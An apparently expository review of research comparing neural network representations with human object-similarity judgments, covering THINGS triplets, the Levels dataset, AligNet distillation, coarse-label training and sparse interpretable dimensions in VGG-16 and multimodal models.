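- One network scored 0.783 on one set of recordings from V1, an early visual area of the brain, and 0.245 on another.
- Untrained networks, which can't identify anything, often predict brain activity fairly well.
- Networks with a higher effective dimensionality predict it better, even after allowing for their size, depth and training. This is the same property that made sources hard to identify in the simulations.

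Most of this evidence comes from brain recordings, but the criticism also applies to the odd-one-out task. The THINGS triplets are randomly chosen photographs that differ in many ways, and researchers usually report the result as a single percentage.

The journal published the article with replies from other researchers. Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos (2023), in *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*, accept that current networks fail many psychological tests, including some tests of similarity judgments. But networks used to rely on texture, and some now rely on shape about as much as people do, so "today's limitations are often tomorrow's success stories". Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) see networks as a chance to build one general framework for psychology that could cover human cognition broadly as well as individual effects.

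Other replies defended benchmarks, and Bowers and colleagues quote several of them in their response, *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision* (2023). DiCarlo and colleagues saw no alternative to open, shared comparisons of models, and reported that Brain-Score would soon include a controlled experiment on shape. In another commentary, Tal Golan, a co-author of the later recovery study, and colleagues argued that controlled experiments depend on the experimenter's theory and may miss what makes realistic scenes difficult, while experiments with large numbers of natural pictures may fail to settle which mechanism is at work. They argued that a good model should account for the results of both.

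Love and Mok cited a more direct test, in which researchers replaced the activity in one layer of a network with linearly converted brain activity recorded for the same picture. The network still recognised objects more often than chance. Bowers and colleagues reply that its accuracy fell from about 80% to under 10% in one experiment, and from about 58% to under 2% in another. They add that even a successful swap wouldn't rule out a confound. If shape and texture are correlated in the pictures, a linear conversion could turn the brain's information about shape into a signal the network uses as information about texture.

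Bowers and colleagues reject several critics' view that they want psychologists to abandon networks, and they list improved networks among the approaches worth pursuing. The critics respond less convincingly to the narrower problem of confounds. Future networks may well pass the tests that today's fail, but an average score over uncontrolled photographs would still not show how they do it. Golan's point also has some merit, because a network may process a cat with elephant skin differently from anything in ordinary photographs.

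### When behaviour and representation come apart

Two networks can behave identically and still differ internally. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes the coordinates of a point and returns the colour there. Since the picture shows the output for every input, the two networks can't be told apart by their outputs.

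One of the networks came from Picbreeder, an experiment in which networks evolved through an open-ended search. The other learned to reproduce the skull through conventional training, which adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the error. Kumar and colleagues converted the evolved network to a standard layered design and displayed the activity of every unit as a picture. The two networks built the skull in very different ways.

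The researchers describe the conventionally trained network as fractured and entangled. In a fractured representation, the information about one concept is split into disconnected pieces, each of which works only in some contexts. In an entangled one, things that should be independent affect each other, as when the units that change a person's hair colour also change the leaves in the background. The evolved network had little of either problem. When the researchers varied its weights, they could change one underlying concept at a time much more easily.

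People's clicks on triplets are outputs too, so a network that matches them might have either a single grouping for animals that it uses everywhere or separate groupings for dogs, fish and birds that happen to give the same answers. The difference would matter to anyone hoping to find one place in the network that stands for "animal". But the evidence comes from tiny networks that each draw one image, and Kumar and colleagues present the extension to large models as a hypothesis.

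How prominent a feature is in a network's representations can also differ from how much the network uses it. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to report two features of a string of 32 ones and zeros. The easy feature was the value of one particular digit, and the hard one was whether four other digits added up to an odd number. Each feature determined one output, and the networks learned to report both perfectly on new strings.

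In the last layer before the output, by contrast, the easy feature accounted for far more of the variation than the hard one. When Lampinen and colleagues plotted the two main directions of variation, they saw two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and hardly any effect of the hard feature.

The gap exists partly because networks learn easy features first, and teaching the hard feature first narrowed it. Hard features can also take more forms inside a network, because there are more ways to compute them. The gap disappeared when the researchers taught the hard feature first and counted every combination of its four digits as part of its representation. They found similar biases in several architectures and in tasks with pictures and language, although some combinations of architecture and task reversed them.

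Suppose the easy feature shifts a representation by 3 in one direction or its opposite, and the hard feature shifts it by 1 along a separate axis. Two inputs that share only the easy feature might have the representations (3, 1) and (3, −1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.8. Two that share only the hard feature might have (3, 1) and (−3, 1), with a similarity of −0.8. By this measure, the first pair is very similar and the second pair is nearly opposite, even though both features matter equally to the output.

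A zero-shot score therefore depends partly on which features are easy for a network to compute. The network will score well if people judge likeness by one of these features, but it may score badly if they judge by a harder one, despite computing that feature perfectly. This could be one reason linear probing, which can strengthen a faint feature, improves so many networks' scores.

A poor match between two similarity matrices also does not prove that one system lacks information the other has. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, give an example with four units that encode compass direction. Each unit responds most strongly to its preferred direction, more weakly to directions on either side, and not at all to those 90 degrees or more away. If the preferred directions are north, east, south and west, a northern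 stimulus activates only the north unit and an eastern one only the east unit, so the similarity between the two responses is 0. If all four preferred directions shift by 45 degrees, both stimuli activate the north-east unit, and the similarity rises to 0.5. A linear readout can recover the direction perfectly in both cases.

### What a careful study does

Unfitted scores are a sensible starting point because, as Avitan and Golan note, a network that hasn't been fitted is unlikely to reach high accuracy by chance. But simple features can dominate an unfitted score, so it helps to also report a fitted score and how flexible the fitting was. Researchers who want to rank networks can also run the recovery simulation on their own candidates and dataset. If the method can't identify a known source, small differences in the ranking mean little.

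For fitted scores, researchers should test on whole objects left out of the fitting, as in the 2022 comparison, but those objects still appear in the same sort of photograph. A more demanding test uses unfamiliar kinds of picture. Bowers and colleagues cite work by Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam, who found no strong match between networks and human brain activity for objects that people had never seen.

Controlled pictures can separate features that normally go together. In the trial with the fox, starfish and cat, for instance, researchers could swap the backgrounds without changing the animals. If the network's choice changes with the background, its earlier agreement with people on other triplets may have depended on backgrounds too. Researchers can also look for pictures on which two models disagree. Avitan and Golan expect such pictures to distinguish between models better than adding more random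 triplets would. Bowers and colleagues are building a collection of controlled tests, called MindSet, to make such work easier.

Changing the picture shows what a network's answers depend on. To learn whether part of its representation contributes to them, researchers have to intervene on that part, which is Freiesleben's second condition for representing a concept. Lampinen and colleagues did this and found that the representations they had measured contributed to the network's answers, including those for the hard feature that barely showed up in the plot. For the classifier that put lizards near fruit, researchers could remove the direction that brings the two together and see whether its answers change. If they don't, the strange grouping exists in the representation, but the network doesn't rely on it to label images.

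## At which levels of category do networks agree with people, and can training close the gap?

The THINGS triplets mostly test broad categories, so they give little idea of how a network compares two dogs, or a dog with a wolf. Psychologists distinguish three levels of category. Dog is at the basic level, which people use most in everyday speech. Animal is a superordinate category, which covers many basic ones, and poodle is a subordinate one. For their 2025 paper, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected a set of human judgments called Levels, which tests broad and narrow distinctions separately.

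### The Levels judgments

Levels contains the odd-one-out choices of 473 online participants, who each judged 330 triplets of ImageNet photographs. Five people judged each triplet. To keep ImageNet's many dog breeds and bird species from dominating, the researchers merged its 1,000 categories into 717 groups, with all dogs in one group, and sampled the groups evenly. They told participants that a choice could depend on what the pictures showed or on how they looked.

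There are three kinds of triplet:

- Broad triplets have three pictures from three different categories, such as a dog, a fish and a lorry.
- Fine triplets have three pictures from the same category.
- Class-boundary triplets have two pictures from one category and one from another.

All three pictures in a fine triplet come from one ImageNet category, so a fine triplet of dogs shows three dogs of the same breed. People have to choose by things like pose, colour and setting. Levels therefore has no triplets in which people judge whether a poodle is more like a spaniel or a husky.

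People took a median of 2.0 seconds to respond to class-boundary triplets, 3.1 to fine ones and 3.3 to broad ones. They also agreed with one another most on the class-boundary ones.

Muttenthaler and colleagues scored each network by how often it matched the majority of the five people. They measured agreement between people by comparing each person's answer with the majority of the other four. Suppose four people choose the lorry and one chooses the fish. A network that chooses the lorry scores 100% on that triplet, but human agreement is 80%, because only four of the five people match the majority of the others.

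A network can therefore score above human agreement on Levels by always predicting people's most common answer, without judging similarity better than people do. Human agreement is still a useful reference point.

These are the scores before any training on human judgments, in percent. Guessing would give 33.3.

| Network | What it learned from | Broad | Fine | Class boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
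| ViT-S (small) | ImageNet labels | 40.1 | 51.3 | 92.2 |
| ViT-B (medium) | ImageNet labels | 36.1 | 46.0 | 88.7 |
| ViT-L (large) | ImageNet labels | 35.5 | 40.8 | 93.7 |
| DINOv1 | ImageNet pictures without labels | 52.4 | 62.9 | 90.1 |
| DINOv2 | More pictures without labels | 57.4 | 57.7 | 89.7 |
| SigLIP | Matching pictures with captions | 46.9 | 53.4 | 82.0 |
| CapPa | Writing captions for pictures | 43.0 | 49.4 | 70.4 |
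| Agreement between people | | 61.9 | 65.9 | 89.2 |

The main text of the article by Muttenthaler and colleagues gives ranges that start at 36.1% for broad triplets and 46.0% for fine ones. The lower scores for ViT-L come from the article's supplement.

ViT-L matched people on class boundaries better than any other network here, but did hardly better than guessing on broad triplets. So a network can separate labelled categories very well and still arrange them relative to one another in a way that makes little sense to people. Larger classifiers also did worse than smaller ones on both broad and fine triplets. The classifiers may be at a slight disadvantage because the researchers took their representations from the layer before the category scores, and in the 2022 comparison on THINGS, ordinary classifiers matched people better at the final layer.

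Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested two of Google's multimodal models, which take pictures and text. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 55.0% on broad triplets, 58.8% on fine ones and 89.2% on class boundaries. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 61.3%, 61.3% and 89.9%. On broad triplets, Gemini 2.5 Pro was within a point of human agreement and did better than all seven image networks in the table. The paper describes both models as especially weak on broad triplets, but it is comparing them with networks retrained on human-like judgments.

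The Gemini models were given a prompt similar to people's instructions and answered in words. Their scores show how they behave on the task but not how their representations are arranged. Both models are also more than a year old, so they are a poor guide to how current models would behave.

### Why ordinary training can leave broad categories unordered

Muttenthaler and colleagues attribute the poor scores on broad triplets to standard training objectives, which don't adequately capture how categories fit into a hierarchy. The way a classifier is trained shows how this can happen. For each picture, the classifier gives every category a score and turns the scores into probabilities. Training then raises the score of the correct category and lowers each wrong one in proportion to the probability it received.

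Suppose a classifier is shown a leopard and assigns a probability of 0.70 to leopard, 0.20 to jaguar, 0.0999 to cheetah and 0.0001 to elephant. Training then lowers the jaguar score 2,000 times as strongly as the elephant score, so nearly all of the correction goes toward separating the leopard from similar cats. Once the network represents elephants and leopards differently enough to avoid confusing them, training has almost no further effect on how far apart it places them.

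The network may still partly organize images into broad categories as a by-product, because animals share features such as eyes and fur. But it can also separate its categories using background or texture, so lizards can end up near fruit.

The same reasoning predicts poor agreement with people within categories. Training doesn't reward a classifier for representing the differences between two leopards, since both have the same label. The scores on fine triplets fit this prediction better than they fit the paper's own summary, that networks capture local similarities well and broad ones poorly. ViT-L scored just 40.8% on fine triplets. Its training seems to have produced good agreement about the borders between labelled categories, but poor agreement about broader and finer distinctions.

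DINOv1 can be compared fairly directly with ViT-B, because both learned from ImageNet pictures and have the same basic design, but DINOv1 used no labels. It scored 16 points higher than ViT-B on broad triplets and 17 points higher on fine ones. The lack of labels can't fully explain this difference, because SigLIP and CapPa learned from captions rather than category labels and also did badly on broad triplets.

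Muttenthaler and colleagues think language models probably have a similar weakness. Predicting the next word mostly requires a model to choose among likely words, so training teaches it little about how those words relate to unlikely ones.

### How AligNet works

If ordinary training provides too little information about broad relations, human judgments could supply it. The 2023 method that preserved local neighbourhoods was an early attempt to use them, but it left the network itself unchanged.

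Retraining a whole network needs far more varied data. The THINGS judgments cover only one picture of each object. When Muttenthaler and colleagues retrained networks directly on them, the networks overfitted. Nearly all became worse at learning ImageNet categories from one example, and they matched even the THINGS judgments less well than networks trained by the method the researchers adopted instead. That method, AligNet, uses an artificial judge to produce as many judgments as needed:

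1. **Fit a teacher.** The teacher is a large version of SigLIP with a linear map fitted to the THINGS judgments. It is the foundation model that reached 61.7% on THINGS, up from 44.2% without the map. The targets are probabilities rather than single choices. They come from VICE, which also estimates how uncertain people are about each triplet. A penalty keeps the map from rearranging the network's local neighbourhoods.
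2. **Cluster ImageNet.** The researchers ran about 1.3 million ImageNet pictures through the teacher and divided them into 500 clusters of nearby representations, without using the labels.
3. **Generate judgments.** They drew ten million triplets, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another. For each triplet, the teacher's similarities gave a probability for each possible odd one out. These probabilities are called soft labels.
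4. **Train the students.** They retrained other networks, the students, to reproduce the teacher's probabilities from their own representations. This is called distillation.

The last step minimises

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{s=1}^{B}\sum_{k=1}^{3} p_{s,k}\log\frac{p_{s,k}}{q_{s,k}} \;+\; \lambda\,\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2 ,$$

where $B$ is the number of triplets in a batch, $p_{s,k}$ is the teacher's probability that picture $k$ is the odd one out in triplet $s$, and $q_{s,k}$ is the student's. The first term is zero when the two agree exactly. The second penalises changes to the student's weights $\theta$ from their starting values $\theta_0$, so that the student keeps most of what it already knew.

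In the earlier triplet of a dog, a sofa and a fish, the network gave the fish a probability of 0.94, the sofa 0.05 and the dog 0.02. Suppose the teacher gives the sofa 0.7, the fish 0.2 and the dog 0.1. The first term is then about 1.76. If training moves the student to 0.5 for the sofa, 0.3 for the fish and 0.2 for the dog, the term falls to about 0.09. This training has to move the student's representation of the dog closer to that of the fish and away from that of the sofa, and the weights it changes also affect the representations of other pictures.

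### What improved

AligNet brought all seven image networks to between 65.7% and 68.6% on broad triplets, above human agreement. On class boundaries they scored between 93.1% and 94.2%. (The main text gives ViT-L 93.24% after training, which would be a fall from 93.67%. The supplement has 94.24%, which fits the small improvement that both report.)

Scores on fine triplets improved less. After training, they ranged from 58.9% to 62.9%, still below human agreement, and the highest was DINOv1's, which had not changed. Any improvement is surprising, because the THINGS judgments don't compare two pictures of the same kind of object.

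An older set of human ratings partly covers the range between broad categories and single breeds, which Levels leaves out. People rated how similar pictures within one category were, such as two animals or two vegetables. AligNet improved the match with these ratings for animals and automobiles, but made no clear difference for fruits, furniture or vegetables. Muttenthaler and colleagues suggest this is because THINGS contains more animals and vehicles.

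Retraining also made the networks more likely to be uncertain about the same triplets as people. The researchers used response time as a rough measure of people's uncertainty and measured the networks' uncertainty by entropy, which is highest when the three possible answers are equally probable. On broad triplets, the rank correlation between these measures ranged from about −0.01 to 0.18 before retraining. The main text reports 0.48 to 0.51 afterwards, but the supplement puts the correlations close to 0.4 for broad triplets and close to 0.5 for class boundaries.

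In one-shot learning tests, a simple classifier gets one labelled picture of each category and has to identify new pictures using the network's representations. AligNet improved accuracy in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset. On a dataset of pet breeds, DINOv2's accuracy rose 2.7-fold.

The researchers also tested AligNet on BREEDS, a set of four tests in which the training and test pictures show different members of a category. A classifier might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and schnauzers and then have to recognise poodles. AligNet helped every type of network on all four tests. On ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that networks tend to get wrong, it raised accuracy by up to 9.5 percentage points.

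Most of the improvement in one-shot learning came from distilling a strong network into the others. It remained when Muttenthaler and colleagues repeated the process with a teacher that had never been fitted to human data. Fitting the teacher to people's judgments added a small but consistent benefit, with higher accuracy in 80 of 110 combinations.

The same control separates the causes of the improvement on broad triplets. The table gives each network's scores before any changes, with only a linear map fitted to THINGS, after distillation without human data, and after the full AligNet process.

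| Network | Unchanged | Linear map only | Distilled without human data | AligNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 36.1 | 41.0 | 56.2 | 67.7 |
| ViT-L | 35.5 | 41.8 | 57.8 | 68.6 |
| DINOv1 | 52.4 | 57.8 | 55.9 | 65.7 |
| DINOv2 | 57.4 | 66.1 | 49.4 | 68.6 |
| SigLIP | 46.9 | 68.2 | 51.7 | 68.5 |
| CapPa | 43.0 | 66.7 | 53.6 | 66.1 |

For the classifiers, about two thirds of the gain on broad triplets came without any human judgments. They even did better than their teacher, which scored 50.2% before its own fitting. This may be because each triplet had two pictures from one cluster and a third from another, which gave the classifiers a lot of practice at relating pictures that were far apart. But such practice can't replace human judgments in general, since distillation without them made DINOv2 eight points worse.

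To see what the human judgments contributed, the researchers compared a ViT-B trained with AligNet to one distilled from the unfitted teacher. They looked for pairs of same-category pictures where the two networks' similarity scores differed most, and asked 49 people to rate how similar the contents of 200 such pairs were, ignoring appearance. The ratings had a rank correlation of 0.64 with AligNet's scores and −0.12 with the other network's. In one pair, both pictures showed a red panda. AligNet placed them close together, while the other network placed them far apart, possibly because of their colour or style. The instruction to ignore appearance probably favoured AligNet, but that alone doesn't satisfactorily explain such a large difference.

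### New concepts or new distances?

AligNet changes which pictures are close together in a network's representation. It could do this by adding groupings that the network lacked, or by giving more weight to groupings it already had. People often do the second, as when someone sorts fruit by colour in one task and by taste in another without learning a new concept. Born and colleagues cite a 1986 finding by Robert Nosofsky that distances in a space can match human similarity judgments very well if each dimension is weighted according to the context.

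For the networks that learned from captions, the evidence suggests that training improved agreement with people by changing the distances between image representations. A linear map raised SigLIP's score on broad triplets from 46.9% to 68.2%, and retraining the whole network added almost nothing. SigLIP must therefore already have had the information that people use to sort broad categories. Most of DINOv2's gain also came from the linear map.

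The classifiers, by contrast, gained much more from AligNet than from the map. ViT-L's score rose by 33 points with AligNet and by six with the map. Training with category labels may have removed information about broad categories from the final layers, or left it in a form that a linear map can't extract. But this comparison overstates the difference, because a penalty limited how much the map could change. In the 2022 comparison, a less restricted probe raised a ViT-L classifier's score on THINGS from 37.0% to 51.4%, while the restricted map raised the score of the ViT-L classifier here from 34.8% to 44.4%. AligNet raised the latter classifier's score to 60.8%, so a good part of the improvement probably did require the network to compute something new.

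The changes inside the retrained networks followed the hierarchy of categories. Pictures of the same subordinate category moved closest together, followed by those of the same basic category and then the same superordinate one. Pictures from different superordinate categories moved apart. In ViT-B, these changes grew from the early layers to the late ones. Accuracy at predicting which small distorted patches look alike to people, which depends on the early layers, hardly changed. This suggests that AligNet mostly left the network's basic visual features alone and changed how the later layers combine them. (The retrained networks also became more like one another, which matters for the question of convergence.)

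Results on BREEDS are some evidence that the new groupings are useful. A classifier trained on some dog breeds recognized other breeds as dogs more accurately after the network was trained with AligNet. But that classifier was separate and placed on top of the network, and Muttenthaler and colleagues did not intervene on a grouping like "animal" to check whether the network itself relies on it.

The new arrangement is also only partly human-like. Each pair of pictures still has the same similarity in every context, and the training data average over people who may disagree. The students also learn the teacher's mistakes. Muttenthaler and colleagues note that human judgments contain contradictions too, so matching them perfectly might not be desirable in a technical system.

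### Human-like groupings from eight labels

If the problem is that training rewards networks for making fine distinctions, another remedy is to train them on broader categories. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, trained networks from scratch on ImageNet with 2 to 64 categories instead of 1,000.

They made most of the labels automatically. They took the representations of all the pictures in an existing network such as CLIP and found the direction along which these varied most. They split the pictures at the median along this direction to get two classes. A second split, along the direction with the next most variation, gave four classes, and a third gave eight. With CLIP, the first direction separated natural things from manufactured ones. Each of the eight classes contained about 94,000 to 221,000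 pictures, which varied widely.

The new networks received only these labels and none of CLIP's weights. For the main experiments, Mehta and Bonner used a small network similar to AlexNet, and trained a second network with the same design, pictures and settings on the usual 1,000 categories. They then compared similarity matrices for the THINGS objects, using 370 objects to choose the best layer of each network and the other 1,484 to calculate the results.

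The network trained on eight classes matched human similarity judgments better than the one trained on 1,000. It did better for 82% of individual objects and, on average, in all ten groups of objects that Mehta and Bonner examined, from living things to clothing. It also scored higher than ten ready-made networks, including versions of CLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3, although they did not test that difference for statistical significance. Three modern architectures also matched human judgments better when trained on eight classes than on 1,000.

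Networks trained with coarse labels on 10,000 pictures, ten from each ImageNet category, matched people better than the network trained with 1,000 category labels on about a million pictures.

One objection is that the labels came from CLIP, which had learned from an enormous number of captions written by people. Eight classes can pass on at most three bits of information per picture, but it took a great deal of knowledge to choose which three. Two of the controls address this:

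- Mehta and Bonner made eight classes by hand from three distinctions: natural or artificial, small or large, and indoor or outdoor. A network trained on these also beat the 1,000-category network on human similarity judgments, though it fell slightly short of the one with labels from CLIP.
- They also took categories from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns in a hierarchy. Networks trained on ten or more WordNet classes beat the 1,000-category network, but those with two, three or four did not.

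So CLIP isn't essential, but the labels have to follow distinctions that matter to people. A network trained on labels based on raw pixels matched brain recordings less well than an untrained network did.

Mehta and Bonner's result and AligNet both show ordinary training going wrong in the same place, but they suggest different explanations. AligNet adds information about human similarity. The coarse labels contain no similarity judgments, yet they still produced a more human-like arrangement, which suggests that the demand for fine distinctions was making the arrangement less human-like. The AligNet control without human data supports this second explanation, because clusters and distillation alone produced most of the classifiers' improvement on broad triplets. Fitting the teacher to human judgments still added between eight and twelve points for those networks, so the two explanations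 are compatible.

The findings seem to conflict over the number of categories. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that networks trained on EcoSet, which has 565 categories, matched people less well on Levels than networks trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000. They think the number of categories is the most likely reason, but their results only weakly support this. They compared four network designs on the three kinds of triplet, and the EcoSet networks did better in six of the twelve comparisons, including three of the four on broad triplets. The ImageNet networks had their clearest advantage on class boundaries, where it helped that Levels uses ImageNet pictures.

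The conflict shrinks further if the number of categories affects both what a network learns and which distinctions dominate the distances between its representations. Training on more categories may force a network to learn more about the world, which would help after linear probing, as with the network trained on 30,000 categories in the 2022 comparison. With fewer categories, broad distinctions may dominate the distances, which helps when researchers use the representations unchanged, as Mehta and Bonner did for the similarity judgments. Their brain data fit this account, since the coarse networks caught up with the 1,000-category network but had no clear lead over it when they allowed a linear reweighting to predict activity in higher visual areas.

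The THINGS comparison also suits coarse training particularly well because its distinctions are mostly broad. Mehta and Bonner averaged each network's representations over all the pictures of an object, which hides any differences between those pictures. They accept that people also recognise things at much finer levels and that eight classes can't teach a network to do so. They suggest training on coarse labels first, then finer ones. Testing the eight-class networks on Levels would show what they lose. If coarse labels mainly enlarge broad distinctions, these networks should do well on broad triplets but worse than ordinary classifiers on class boundaries.

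## Which properties of images do people and networks go by?

A network can make the same choices as people for different reasons. To find those reasons, researchers use the choices to infer a short list of image properties that would explain them.

### From choices to dimensions

*Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* introduced the method now used for the THINGS judgments. Earlier researchers had asked people to list the properties of objects, but people leave a lot out. For example, hardly anyone would mention that a tomato can be thrown. Yet someone shown a tomato, a lipstick and a rock might put the tomato with the lipstick because both are red, or with the rock because both can be thrown.

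The method gives every object a score on each of several dozen dimensions. The scores start out random, so at first the dimensions mean nothing. The similarity of objects i and j is the sum of the products of their scores,

$$S_{ij} = \sum_f x_{if}\,x_{jf},$$

and the softmax formula turns the three similarities in a triplet into probabilities. A computer then adjusts the scores to minimise

$$-\sum_{s} \log p(\text{human choice in trial } s) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{i,f} x_{if}, \qquad x_{if} \ge 0.$$

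The first term falls as people's choices become more probable. The second rises as any score increases, so a score stays above zero only if it helps enough with the predictions. Most scores end up at or near zero, which is what "sparse" means here. In the original work, the typical object had non-zero scores on 14 of 49 dimensions. People then look at the highest-scoring objects on each dimension and name it, for example "animal-related" or "red".

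Some invented scores show how the dimensions produce a choice:

| | Food | Red | Can be thrown | Cosmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Lipstick | 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Rock | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |

The similarity is 1.2 between the tomato and the lipstick, all from redness, 0.75 between the tomato and the rock, and 0 between the lipstick and the rock. The rock is therefore the odd one out with a probability of about 0.52, the lipstick with 0.33 and the tomato with 0.16. The tomato's high food score has no effect, because neither of the other objects is food.

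The sparsity and non-negativity constraints make the dimensions readable. Without them, rotating all the scores together would leave every similarity unchanged, so countless sets of dimensions would predict the choices equally well. Suppose a dog scores (1, 0) on "animal" and "tool", and a hammer scores (0, 1). After a rotation of 45 degrees, the dog has (0.71, 0.71) and the hammer (−0.71, 0.71). Their similarity is still 0, but neither axis now stands for animals or tools. Non-negativity rules out this version because the hammer has a negative score. The sparsity penalty also counts against it, since the sizes of each object's scores now add up to 1.41 instead of 1.

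Negative scores would also be a problem because two negative numbers have a positive product. A hammer and a cloud could then count as similar because neither is an animal. When all scores are zero or higher, objects count as similar only because of properties they both have, and one dimension can't cancel out another.

The dimensions are also fairly stable. When the researchers repeated the fitting from different random starts, about 39 of the roughly 49 dimensions in one run had a close match in another. The full set of 4.7 million judgments later gave 66 dimensions. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists them, including "food-related", "textile", "weapon-related or danger-related", "circular or round" and several colours. One weakness is that people judged only one picture of each object. *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions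 in the human visual system* points out that if the apple in the picture was red, the scores don't account for green apples.

(Sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to look for concepts in large models, rely on a similar idea but learn their features from activations instead of choices.)

### A classifier compared with people

Mahner and colleagues used this approach to compare people with VGG-16, a classifier trained on ImageNet labels. They recorded the network's representations of 24,102 pictures, 13 for each THINGS object, at the layer just before the category scores, and used these to generate its choices on 20 million triplets. They then used VICE, a newer version of the method, to fit one set of dimensions to the network's choices and another to the 4.7 million human ones.

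People's choices gave 68 dimensions and the network's gave 70. The similarity matrices built from the two sets had a correlation of 0.55, a moderate agreement. The agreement depended on many dimensions, since it took 40 of the network's 70 to capture 95% of what the full set explained about human similarities.

Two members of the laboratory sorted the dimensions into semantic, visual, mixed and unclear, without knowing which came from people. Semantic dimensions concern what a thing is or what it is for, such as food or technology, and visual ones concern how it looks, such as round, green or stringy. Mixed ones combine the two, such as "green and organic". Most of the human dimensions were semantic and only a few were mixed, while the network had a much larger share of visual and mixed ones. The two raters agreed on about 82% of dimensions, and a third rater settled the rest. A separate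 check that used a language model's representations of text found a similar pattern, so the raters' habits probably don't explain the result.

VGG-16 is an old design, and the result might have been peculiar to it. Mahner and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with four other networks: ResNet50, DenseNet, Barlow Twins and CLIP. All had more visual and mixed dimensions than people did. Barlow Twins learns without labels, so training on category names can't be the only cause. CLIP had a smaller visual bias than the others but still had one, although it learns from captions. It also learned from far more varied pictures, so the comparison doesn't show whether the captions or the variety helped. (These analyses compare each network with people; *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* is concerned with what many networks share with one another.)

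The task may explain part of the contrast. People making the THINGS judgments were asked to focus on the object, which probably encouraged them to think about what it was. The networks were given no equivalent instruction. Mahner and colleagues also accept that people may rely mostly on visual properties when they recognise an object at a glance. Their result is about similarity judgments, which may draw on a good deal of knowledge that recognition doesn't need.

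### The animal dimension

One of VGG-16's dimensions seemed to represent animals. Its highest-scoring pictures resembled those of people's animal dimension, and the two were one of the more closely correlated pairs. Someone searching the network for the human concept of an animal might reasonably have concluded that they had found it.

Mahner and colleagues also ran three common interpretability checks on the network's dimensions. The checks required scores for new pictures, so the researchers first fitted a linear map from the network's activations to the dimensions.

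- Heat maps marked the parts of a picture that most affected its score on a dimension. The marked parts generally fitted the name that people had given the dimension.
- An image generator produced new pictures with the highest possible scores. They showed the named property.
- The researchers edited the colour, shape or background of pictures, and the scores mostly changed as the names would predict.

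The differences appeared only when they compared the network's scores with the human ones, picture by picture. The human dimension had high scores for animals throughout, but the network's had very low scores for some of them and high scores for cages, mesh and various natural objects. A dimension that seemed to mean "string" also had high scores for things unrelated to string, possibly because they were thin and curved.

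Mahner and colleagues don't establish why cages and mesh scored highly. One guess is that cages did because they often appear in photographs of animals, and mesh did because its fine repeated pattern is a little like fur or scales.

The checks missed the problem because they mostly show what can raise a score. A generator set to maximize the score can produce a convincing animal even if a cage would also score well. A heat map of a high-scoring dog can pick out the dog, but it doesn't show that another dog scores almost nothing. To find the boundaries of a concept, researchers also need pictures that fit the concept but score low, and pictures that score high without fitting it. A safety check built on this dimension would overlook some animals and react to empty cages.

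The problem may also affect the sorting of dimensions into semantic and visual, because raters inferred what each dimension meant from sample pictures. A rater could easily class the network's "animal" dimension as semantic. If there are other dimensions like it, the network's representations are even less semantic than the ratings suggest.

### The same choice for different reasons

Mahner and colleagues also used the dimensions to work out what a particular choice depended on. They removed one dimension at a time, recalculated the probabilities and measured how much the probability of the original choice changed.

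In the invented example, the rock is the odd one out with a probability of 0.52. Without the red dimension, the tomato and the lipstick have nothing in common, and the probability falls to 0.24. Removing the food dimension changes nothing, so the choice depends on redness. A network might also choose the rock, but because the tomato and the lipstick are both shiny. Removing its shiny dimension, rather than its red one, would then change the probability. The two choices would count as agreement in an accuracy score even though they depend on different properties.

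Mahner and colleagues identified the most important dimension for people and for the network in each of 10 million triplets. Semantic dimensions were the most important for people, and visual and mixed ones for the network. The difference was greater than the ratings of the dimensions alone suggested. In a sizable fraction of triplets, people and the network made the same choice based on very different dimensions.

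The finding extends the experiments by Dujmović and colleagues, who added pixels to pictures so that different features produced matching similarities. It shows that the same can happen with ordinary, unaltered photographs, because what a thing is and how it looks go together often enough in them that judging by either gives the same answer.

However, the removal changed the fitted scores, not VGG-16 itself. It therefore shows which properties best account for the similarities in one layer, but not that the network needs its "animal" dimension to label a picture of a dog, as Freiesleben's second condition for representing a concept would require.

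### Asking a model instead of reading its activations

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave the same 4.7 million triplets to two models. ChatGPT-3.5, which couldn't process pictures, received the names and short definitions of the three objects, while Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received the photographs. From each model's answers, the researchers kept 66 dimensions, to match the number for people.

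Of the 66 dimensions in each set, 60 were easy to name for ChatGPT, 57 for Gemini and 62 for people. All three sets included animals, food, vehicles and electronics. Du and colleagues found a human counterpart for 31 of ChatGPT's dimensions and 42 of Gemini's. However, they counted any correlation above 0.4 as a strong match, and two dimensions with a correlation of 0.4 share only 16% of their variance. The animal dimension in VGG-16 had a correlation above 0.4 with its human counterpart but still included cages.

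The differences ran the opposite way from those in VGG-16. People had dimensions for white, red and black, and neither model did. The models had narrower semantic dimensions, such as vegetables, headwear and livestock, where people had broader groups like food. Some human dimensions were split in two in the models, and others were merged. Gemini had one dimension for insects where people had two, "animal-related" and "disgusting".

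People also used more properties at once than the models did. Du and colleagues needed 7 to 13 dimensions per object to keep 95 to 99% of the accuracy in predicting people's choices, but 2 to 10 for Gemini's and 3 to 8 for ChatGPT's.

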